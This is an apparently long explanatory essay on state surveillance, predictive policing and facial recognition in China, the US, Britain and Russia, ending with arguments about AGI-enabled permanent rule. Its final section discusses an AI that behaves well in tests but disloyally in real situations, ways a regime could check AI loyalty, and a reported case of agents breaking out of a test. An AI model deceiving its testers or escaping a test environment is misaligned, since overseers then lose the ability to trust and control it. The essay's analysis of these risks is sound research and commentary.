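The clearest Chinese case of function creep happened outside Xinjiang and needed very little AI. During the Covid pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured code on their phones to enter shops, offices and stations. Local authorities issued the codes based on test results and travel records. People with a green code could enter, while those with a red code could be quarantined. In April 2022 several small banks in Henan province froze customers' deposits. In June, customers who planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that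 their codes had turned red.

Zhengzhou's disciplinary inspectors admitted within weeks that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 871 were outside the city and had only scanned one of its venue codes. The inspectors punished five officials, who they said had acted without authority. The admission is unusually strong evidence of what happened because it went against the city's interest. It is weaker evidence of who ordered it, because the inspectors belonged to the same local Party apparatus as the people they were investigating.

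Officials, not an algorithm, singled out the depositors. They identified them as bank customers and changed their codes, which restricted their movement at the checks people already passed through every day. This failed to prevent protest. Hundreds of depositors gathered in Zhengzhou on 10 July, where men in plain clothes attacked them, and the authorities soon began to repay those with smaller sums. The codes largely disappeared when the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy that December.

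### What the social credit system is

Many accounts describe China's social credit system as a score that rises and falls with a citizen's behaviour. According to an April 2026 article by Global Voices, an international network of writers, the system tracks people's purchases, social connections and speech, and restricts their access to payment systems and travel when their scores are low. The article cites no source for this. Sania and colleagues also mention the system in passing as an example of behavioural scoring.

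The Chinese government's 2014 plan for a social credit system covers a loose collection of measures meant to make people and companies obey the law and keep their contracts, and much of it concerns businesses. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, and Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, both read the regulations and reported that there was no national score for citizens. The part that affects individuals most is a blacklist run by the Supreme People's Court. If someone can pay a court-ordered debt but refuses, the court can publish their name and stop them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets.

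The popular version seems to have merged this blacklist with local points schemes and a commercial score. Some local governments tried out points schemes, such as the one in the city of Rongcheng, where residents started with 1,000 points. Ant, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the commercial score, Sesame Credit, which gave customers benefits such as rentals without a deposit. Neither was a national system of political control.

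The blacklist can still do serious harm. By the end of 2018 it had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets, according to official figures. The people kept off planes include Liu Hu, an investigative journalist who had lost a defamation case. But the restriction follows from a court judgment, not from software that rates a person's character. Published regulations are better evidence of what the central government authorises than of how local officials behave, as the Henan case shows.

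### Language models for police and censors

Hash matching can find only files that are already on a list, whereas a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can assess whether a new message is a complaint about the police. Since 2025 there has been growing evidence that people working for the Chinese state want to use such models in this way, although most of it concerns plans and tools rather than results.

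In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a dataset of about 133,000 examples that a security researcher had found on an unsecured server. It contained instructions for a language model to pick out sensitive posts about pollution, food safety, financial fraud, labour disputes, Taiwan and other subjects. One example was a complaint that local police officers extorted money from entrepreneurs. The dataset's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a phrase Chinese officials use for censorship and propaganda. The leak is good evidence that someone was building an automated censor, but TechCrunch could not establish who was building it or whether it had been used.

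In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were writing sales material and fixing code for a tool to monitor Western social media for posts about protests against China. The users claimed to send their findings to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's freely available model. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a "warning model" that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The proposed model resembles the Xinjiang platform's rules about movement, but the proposal is not evidence that anyone built it.

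Another OpenAI report, in February 2026, described a user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on campaigns to harass critics of the government abroad. These documents described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. AI developers' reports like OpenAI's draw on what users wrote when they did not expect an audience. They are also incomplete, because OpenAI can observe only its own customers, not police who use a Chinese model. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in presenting its Chinese rivals as instruments of the state.

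The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported in December 2025 that Chinese state-backed laboratories were developing language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion. If these models work, the police will need fewer officers who can read those languages. Several Chinese police forces announced in 2025 that they had connected models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to their internal systems. These announcements are weak evidence of daily use, because officials can gain credit for adopting AI whether or not it helps them.

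Censorship of the chatbots themselves is easier to verify because anyone can ask them questions. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*, which is mainly about China's and Russia's exports, notes that Chinese models will not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

### Error rates, coverage and other gaps

The evidence that surveillance did harm in Xinjiang is about as strong as evidence from a closed state can be. The app's code, leaked records, and testimony from officials and former detainees emerged separately. Together they show that officials interned people for lawful conduct after the platform flagged them. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that abuses in the region may amount to crimes against humanity.

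Nobody outside the Chinese state knows the platform's error rate. Calculating it would require knowing how many of the people flagged were planning violence and how many attackers the platform missed, and the leaked documents never define terrorism. The Chinese government said in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident and credited its own measures, but it also controls reporting on violence there. Even if the claim is true, the authorities had interned a large part of the population and put checkpoints across the region, which could explain the absence of attacks without the software.

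How far the surveillance reaches is nearly as uncertain. Local governments ordered officials to gather data from "everyone in every household", but the orders don't prove that they succeeded. When a phone dropped off the network, the app let an officer record that the owner had left Xinjiang, which suggests that the platform could not follow people into other provinces. CETC also built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims, under a contract worth nearly $43 million, according to a procurement document from January 2020. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the authorities there use the system. After protests against Covid controls in late 2022, police elsewhere in China apparently still searched phones by hand, one at a time.

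The detailed evidence from inside the Xinjiang system dates mostly from 2016 to 2019, before modern language models existed. It shows how much repression a government could organise with simple rules, plentiful data and a very large number of officials.

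## What has been documented in policing outside China

Researchers and journalists have obtained the forecasts or matches produced by some police software outside China, along with records of what happened next. Nobody has obtained both for the Xinjiang platform. The evidence is best for the United States and Britain. It is thinner for Russia, where most of it comes from court files and from people the police detained.

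### Forecasting where crime will happen

PredPol, a California company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known place-based program. It divided a city into squares about 150 metres across and told officers each day which squares were likeliest to have a crime. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the algorithm was originally meant to predict seismic activity after an earthquake. The developers reasoned that a burglary, like an earthquake, makes another one nearby more likely for a while. In the version they published in 2015, the expected rate of crime in square n at time t is

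λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the square's usual rate. The sum adds one term for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. Each term shrinks as time passes after the crime, at a speed set by ω. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.

PredPol's formula does not include race, which the company argued removed any possibility of the civil rights violations seen with rival products, according to The Markup (2021). But the algorithm learns only from crimes that police have recorded, and those records depend partly on where police patrol.

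Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. The police have ten patrols, and each discovers five offences a month wherever it works. Last month, by chance, six patrols worked in North and four in South, so the police recorded 30 offences in North and 20 in South. If the software now assigns patrols in proportion to recorded offences, North gets six again and the patrols find 30 and 20 again. The records match the forecast every month, and nobody learns that the districts have the same amount of crime.

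Software that identifies hotspots increases the error. Suppose three patrols always stay in each district and the other four go wherever the records show more crime. North then gets seven patrols and South gets three, so the records change to 35 and 15. The gap between the districts has doubled, although nobody in either has behaved differently.

Victims' reports weaken this loop, because they reach the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose victims in each district report 40 more offences a month. If the software divides patrols in proportion to the records, and North has a share s of the patrols this month, its share next month will be

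(40 + 50s) / 130

Starting from 60%, North's share falls to 54%, then to 51%, and keeps moving towards half. With hotspot software, it doesn't move back towards half. Police record 75 offences in North and 55 in South, so North still ranks first and gets the four extra patrols every month. The feedback loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that only the police discover, and for software that sends officers to the top of a ranking, as PredPol did.

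Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit in San Francisco, tested this in 2016 with police records from Oakland, California. They chose drug offences, which victims seldom report. They combined a national survey of drug use with Oakland population data and estimated that drug users lived throughout the city. But the police's drug arrests for 2010 clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, which were poorer and had more non-white residents. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common there than elsewhere, according to the American Mathematical Society.

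Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records to produce a forecast for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to places where they were already making arrests. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated rates of drug use were similar in the two groups.

A second experiment assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would find 20% more crime there than they otherwise would. The algorithm then predicted crime with increasing confidence in the squares it had already chosen. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) points out that this result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong, because targeted patrols would make representative records unrepresentative.

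No police force used the software in this way. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defence of the product, which mostly forecast crimes that victims report, but PredPol was also conceding that the loop exists. The company has better evidence from Los Angeles, where patrols followed the software on some days and police analysts' forecasts on others, and the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly. However, the researchers included founders of the company, and the analysts also worked from police records, so their forecasts could have shared the software's bias.

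### Checking real forecasts

In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo, two American news organisations, analysed 5.9 million PredPol crime forecasts for 38 cities and counties. The neighbourhoods that the software flagged most often tended to be poorer and to have more Black and Latino residents. But in the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrests in flagged areas were no more common on days with a forecast than on other days. The analysis supports the claim that forecasts reflect past police records, but not that they led to more arrests. Officers may often have ignored the forecasts.

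Two years later the journalists tested whether the forecasts came true. If police patrol a square where the software forecast a crime and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) therefore excluded every square that an officer had visited. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, could supply enough patrol data for this.

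The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts made for police in Plainfield between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported. This doesn't show that the software was worse than an experienced officer's guess, because crime is rare in any one map square on a given day. In the developers' trials, the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. But a Plainfield officer who treated a forecast as grounds for suspicion would have been wrong more than 99% of the time.

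### Chicago's list of people

In 2013, the Chicago police tested the first version of their Strategic Subject List, which was meant to forecast who would be involved in a shooting. It held 426 names and relied on links between people who had been arrested together. Like the rules in Xinjiang, it could make someone a suspect because of people they knew. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, learned that he was on the list when an officer came to warn him against committing further crimes, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. McDaniel later told The Verge that repeated police visits had made neighbours suspect him of being an informer, and that he was shot because of it.

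Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated this first version in 2016. They matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, so the programme had not protected them. The list was meant to identify future victims, but it included only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the following year.

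People on the list were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The software may have identified some gunmen correctly, but Saunders and colleagues thought it more likely that detectives used the list to find suspects after a shooting. In that case, the forecast helped produce the arrests that seemed to confirm it. This would be the same loop as in the two districts, but with forecasts about people instead of places.

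The police defended later versions of the list, saying in 2016 that more than 70% of the people shot that year had been on it. By then the list scored hundreds of thousands of people from 0 to 500. A list that long will contain most victims of gun violence, but it gives an officer little help in deciding whom to visit. Chicago's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the scores were unreliable and that the police could penalise people for arrests that had never led to a conviction. The police had stopped using the programme two months earlier.

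### From a camera image to the wrong man

Robert Williams's case is the best documented of the American wrongful arrests because his lawsuit brought out the police records. In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A security camera filmed the thief in poor light. He wore a baseball cap and never looked straight at the camera.

Five months later an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched a database of 49 million photographs with a still from the film. Williams's expired driving licence came ninth on the ranked list of similar faces. The examiner sent it to Detroit with a warning that the match was only an investigative lead, not grounds for an arrest.

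A Detroit detective put the licence photograph into a line-up of six pictures and showed them to a security contractor. She had watched the film but never seen the thief in person, and she chose Williams. The police obtained a warrant without checking where he had been on the day of the theft, and in January 2020 they arrested him on his front lawn while his wife and two young daughters watched.

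At the police station the next day, detectives showed Williams the still. He held it beside his face and told them it was not him. One detective said the computer must have got it wrong, but they held him until that evening, about 30 hours after the arrest, and released him on bail. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

The line-up did not independently confirm the software's match. The software had searched millions of faces for those most like the man in the film, so a witness who knew him only from the same film would naturally find one of those faces familiar, whoever it belonged to. A mistaken identification becomes more convincing as the software gets better at finding lookalikes.

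Officers treated an unreliable lead as an identification when they arrested Williams. Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000, and its police may no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. In 2020 James Craig, then the city's police chief, had said that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it by itself.

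By January 2025 the Washington Post knew of eight Americans, most of them Black, whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people with no evidence besides a match. Eight is a minimum, since many departments don't tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because the number of searches American police have run is unknown.

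### Live facial recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes figures that American departments mostly do not. In its live facial recognition system, cameras on a van film passers-by, and software scores each face's similarity to those on a watchlist prepared in advance. The threshold for a match is at least 0.6 and usually 0.64, according to the Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. When a score exceeds it, officers nearby compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the software deletes the face data immediately.

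The most recent annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives more than three million faces scanned, ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) adds that 203 deployments produced 2,077 alerts. Police put the number of faces scanned in all of 2025 at 4.2 million, and by November 2026 the force had credited the technology with more than 3,000 arrests since the start of 2024, as UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reported.

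Results from individual deployments vary widely:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | Not given | 1 | 173 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2026 | Not given | 214 | Not given | 121 |
| British Transport Police, railway stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

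The Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* and LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, and the carnival figures come from Arab 48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026). The railway police spent more than £320,000 on their trial, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. They deliberately started with a short watchlist, so the trial's results reflect the list more than the cameras.

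The Met advertises a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is ten errors divided by three million faces. A rate calculated this way will always look tiny because almost no one who walks past a camera is on a watchlist. The share of alerts that were wrong is more useful, and it was also low, at about one in 200. The Met does not report how many wanted people walked past without an alert, and probably cannot know.

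Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. Most of the others correctly identified people the police had no reason to arrest, such as registered sex offenders who were obeying court conditions. At the 2026 carnival, the cameras picked out 86 registered sex offenders, and police arrested seven of them.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged by the Met's facial recognition were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias or to rule one out. None of the ten was arrested. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped near London Bridge in February 2024 after a false match, found the experience "intimidating".

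British police avoid the mistakes made in Detroit mainly because of how they use the software. They compare faces with a short watchlist instead of 49 million photographs, set a threshold for matches, and have an officer who can check the person's identity on the spot. These protections may weaken as the system grows. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for British police, told LBC that he wants a national watchlist of serious offenders. In November 2026 the Met began a trial in which 100 officers can compare a photograph taken on a phone with its whole custody database, though only in limited circumstances.

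Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects more to the scanning itself than to the errors. Police scanned three million people's faces in a year to arrest 962 people, which is more than 3,000 scans for each arrest. Whether scanning someone's face and then deleting the data harms that person is a question of values, so error rates can't settle it.

### The Moscow metro

On 1 May 2022 Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in central Moscow holding a poster against the war in Ukraine. A little over a week later, police stopped him in a metro station on his way to an anti-war protest and told him that the metro's facial recognition system had flagged him because of his activism. They let him go after a few hours, then detained him again on his way home, and a man from the police's anti-extremism centre advised him to stay away from demonstrations because he had a young child. Police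 detained him in the metro three more times by September.

His account appears in Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, the fullest investigation of the system. The city calls the system Sfera ("sphere"). Cameras photograph passengers as they walk through the gates, and software compares their faces with a database. If it finds someone on a police list, officers arrive within seconds or minutes.

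Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that Moscow's cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Most of these protesters were arrested in 2021 after attending anti-government demonstrations. In 2022 the police also began using the software before protests. OVD-Info, an independent group that monitors repression in Russia, counted at least 141 people detained preventively that year, usually on public holidays or when anger about the war was high.

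The news agency interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations, and all but one had understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. One was on his way to the theatre with his family, and another was taking her mother to a doctor. Police held them for ten minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them. At least 12 signed a paper promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning against it.

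These interviews cannot show how many activists the cameras missed, because Reuters spoke only to people the police had caught. They also rely on what officers told detainees. The court files are independent evidence, because several mention a facial recognition algorithm directly. Courts gave defendants little protection. Of 153 guilty outcomes that defendants appealed, about 90% stood, according to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*.

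Sometimes officers could not explain an alert. In June 2022 police detained a journalist named Ivanov as he entered the metro, though he had no criminal record and had not attended any recent protest. The International Press Institute reported that officers knew only that Sfera had flagged him. His news outlet realised that the system had used a photograph the outlet had posted on its Telegram channel when police released him after he had covered an anti-war demonstration in St Petersburg. He was one of 43 people detained in the metro at the time.

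Russian police have since used the same cameras to catch men avoiding military service, a rights group told The Insider (*Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders*). One was a 19-year-old still preparing to challenge his call-up. There is much less evidence of this use than of the detention of protesters, but this use fits the same pattern of function creep.

### Number plates and immigration enforcement in the United States

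Flock Safety's cameras record each passing car's number plate, make, colour and visible features, such as a roof rack. The comparison of six surveillance systems found that these cameras were spreading with little oversight. An officer in one town can search the cameras of every other customer that shares its data, but must type in a reason. Flock logs the searches and reasons, and outsiders have used these logs to see what officers were looking for.

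In May 2025 the news site 404 Media examined Flock search logs from Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police around the country had run for federal agents or for immigration-related reasons. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports people, had no contract with Flock at the time but could get the data by asking a local officer. Illinois forbids its police to share such data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 state officials found that another federal agency, Customs and Border Protection, had been able to search Illinois cameras directly under a pilot programme, which Flock then paused.

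Officers also used the network against protests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, studied about 12 million searches made between December 2024 and October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of them in connection with demonstrations. Some officers entered the name of the protest as the reason for the search. This is good evidence of the search's purpose, because the officer had no motive to invent a protest, but it doesn't show whether anyone was stopped or arrested as a result. Many other entries give only a word such as "investigation", so hundreds is probably an underestimate.

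ICE agents also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government databases holding about 200 million images. 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025, and in January 2026 Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. People cannot refuse a scan, according to an internal document, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. Biometric Update's *Russia uses its facial recognition system to show reporters who's the boss* notes that agents were increasingly using the app to identify protesters.

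The app also makes mistakes. In an Oregon case, an agent testified that it had returned two different names for the same woman. Members of Congress reported that ICE told them a match counted as definitive and could outweigh a birth certificate. If agents follow that rule, they skip the human check that the Michigan examiner asked for and British police rely on.

In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir, a data analysis company, about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose whom to arrest and track who has left the country. Palantir also built a tool called ELITE, which shows agents a map of possible targets with a score for how likely each person is to live at a given address. Some of the addresses came from the health department. People who gave an address to get medical care had no reason to expect immigration agents to use it to find them.

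These tools are better documented than their effects. Contracts and leaked manuals show what ICE bought and what it intended to do, but arrests also rose because the agency received far more money and officers. Nobody outside the agency can yet tell how much the software contributed to the increase.

### Bans, court rulings and the EU AI Act

San Francisco became the first large American city to ban police use of facial recognition in May 2019, and Boston and Portland followed in 2020. Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its headquarters, banned predictive policing in June 2020. Enforcing the bans has been harder than passing them. The Washington Post found that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run searches for them. New Orleans restricted facial recognition but allowed some searches, and its police then received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, until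 the Post began asking questions in 2025.

Some police forces gave up systems that did not work well enough to justify their cost. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the budget, after its own inspector general could not show that it reduced crime. The company, renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. In 2025 Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, ended their contracts with Flock over who could search the data from its license plate cameras, although the cameras worked as the company had promised.

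Courts have reached different conclusions about facial recognition, depending largely on the rules governing its use. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policy gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy was lawful, in a case brought by Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch, who sought to appeal. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a dedicated law and a regulator with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. That month, the data protection regulator published an audit of the Met that found more urgent problems in searches of recorded images than in live scanning, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in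 Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him within days and arrested him at a metro station. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester violated his right to privacy, and that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. The court could do little to enforce the ruling, because Russia had already left the Council of Europe, which oversees compliance with the court's judgments, and had stopped answering the court's letters.

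The European Union's AI Act is the broadest legal limit so far. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Four of them bear on policing:

- Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, with the exceptions below.
- Nobody may use AI to predict that a particular person will commit a crime if the prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits.
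- Nobody may build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras.
- Nobody may use biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions or religion, although police may sort images that they hold lawfully.

The EU's AI Act lets each member country allow police to use real-time facial recognition in three situations: searching for missing people or victims of abduction and trafficking, preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years. Police need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security. It also permits facial recognition searches of recorded footage. It classes these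 as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

PredPol's forecasts about places would mostly be legal under these rules, but a list like Chicago's might be illegal if it relied on profiling alone. Using Sfera against people on their way to a protest would be illegal unless a government called it a national security matter. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Budapest Pride and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. More than 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and the police announced that they would not fine them. Civil liberties groups argued that the law broke the AI Act, but the government could reply that matching faces after the event was not real-time identification.

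### Systems that fail and systems that work

Robert Williams went to jail after the Michigan software misidentified him. In Moscow, police detained Andrey Chernyshov for seven hours after the software identified him correctly. These harms differ in whether perfect accuracy would have prevented them. It would have kept Williams out of jail, but it would have made Chernyshov's detention more certain.

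A system can work in one respect and fail or cause harm in another. The camera recognised the journalist Ivanov correctly, so any fault lay in the list. In Chicago the software identified few of the people who were later shot, but it could still have given detectives names to investigate. Flock's cameras probably read the protesters' plates correctly, and the harm came from the purpose of the search.

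Whether a system works also depends on what its operators want from it. The Xinjiang platform was poor at detecting terrorists, but it may have been very good at finding people who used a file-sharing app. Officials who wanted to discourage religious practice and foreign contacts had little reason to mind that the people they interned were harmless.

A more accurate algorithm should lead to fewer arrests like that of Williams, provided that officers don't trust it more than it deserves, but it would also help the Moscow police recognise more of the people on their lists and waste less time on strangers. Audits, higher thresholds and tests for racial bias reduce the harm from errors but don't protect an activist whom the camera identifies correctly. Protecting him would require limits on whom the police may look for and how long they may keep the data.

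Chernyshov's detentions are more relevant than Williams's arrest to whether surveillance strengthens a regime, but neither case settles the question. In June, after two detentions and a threat, Chernyshov went out again and gave away anti-war badges.

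## Why some safety researchers fear permanent totalitarian rule

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession, far more than protest, has decided how long the harshest regimes last. The cameras in the Moscow metro help police find protesters, but they don't determine who will rule Russia after Vladimir Putin. Safety researchers still cite Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), when they discuss permanent tyranny.

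### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Nazi rule ended after less than 13 years. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin's death in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China moved from totalitarian to authoritarian rule soon after Mao died in 1976. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky. He admits that history offers few cases and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as a single observation because the governments fell together.

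He concludes that the world was mostly lucky. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and it took a world war to remove him. Stalin and Mao died in office. Communist rule was very secure while their policies starved millions of people. It softened later, when conditions were better, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned China's farms to private hands, and Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms that got out of control.

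Caplan traces these changes of heart to the outside world. People in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but a closed country learns little from others and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian government must therefore choose between exposing its future leaders to ideas that weaken their faith and becoming too weak to defend itself.

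A totalitarian world government would not face that choice, because its officials would have no freer country to envy and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the twentieth century, as long as none of those states liberalised.

Caplan wrote that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". Surveillance works mainly against resistance at home, which plays almost no part in his account. He argued that after Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a nation in fear. The danger to the regime came from officials who hid their doubts while they rose through the party, and street cameras don't reveal what officials privately think. Caplan worried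 more about brain scans that might expose hidden sceptics, genetic screening of future officials, drugs that make people docile, and treatments that keep a dictator alive.

He then put numbers on his fear. He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and how that chance would change under various conditions:

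| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that his estimates involve guesswork. The gap between 0.1% and 25% is more informative than any single figure because it shows how much his fear depends on political unification. His numbers also imply that he put the chance of a single world state at no more than one in five, since a higher chance would alone push his total above 5%. He did not include surveillance among his conditions.

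The chapter also barely mentions artificial intelligence. In a footnote, Caplan reports Nick Bostrom's suggestion that one country could use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest. Caplan replies that modern communications make it highly implausible for anyone to keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough long enough to do this.

### The AGI lock-in argument

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give AI a much larger role. Lukas Finnveden, the lead author, did most of the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Caplan's dictators had no way to make sure that their successors would share their goals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could provide one, in three steps:

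1. People will be able to store detailed goals for a very long time without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they will be able to build institutions run by AGI that pursue those goals competently and faithfully.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

These researchers assume that AGI would cost no more than a human worker, but their argument doesn't require superintelligence. It doesn't require a tyrant either, because the same methods could preserve democratic elections or a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

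The first step addresses a weakness of written rules, which is that the people who wrote them may be dead when new cases arise. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a moral problem created by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could instead store a mind, either an AI or a digital copy of a human brain, that knew the views of the regime's founders in detail and could apply them to new cases.

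The stored data would also have to survive hardware faults. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit and goes by the majority. If each copy has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is

3p² − 2p³

If each of three copies of the institution's goals has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in a hundred million. The calculation fails if one event, such as a fire in a data centre, damages every copy at once, so the institution would keep copies in many places. Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid, and most of it is ordinary engineering. However, preserving a record of the goals doesn't ensure that anyone will follow them.

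The second step is obedience, which depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved this problem, but argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant regime could ban competing systems and take as long as it liked over safety checks. The AI's values would have to be close to the founders' but need not be identical. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world instead.

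An AI that was loyal at first might still change as it learned, but the regime could check for this. If an AI judge had spent fifty years enforcing the regime's founding law, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original judge before a difficult ruling, tell it the facts and compare the two verdicts. It could also give many copies the facts in different orders and take a majority vote. If some argument kept weakening the copies' loyalty, the regime could stop its AI systems from ever hearing that argument. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

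Finnveden and colleagues point out that testers cannot simulate every situation, so a disloyal AI might behave well in every test and badly only in a situation it recognised as real. They propose supervising the system and directly inspecting its internal computations, but are unsure how readable those computations will be. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift, though they cannot rule out every source of it. This is the least certain of the three steps. Developers are still far from reliable control of AI. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test.

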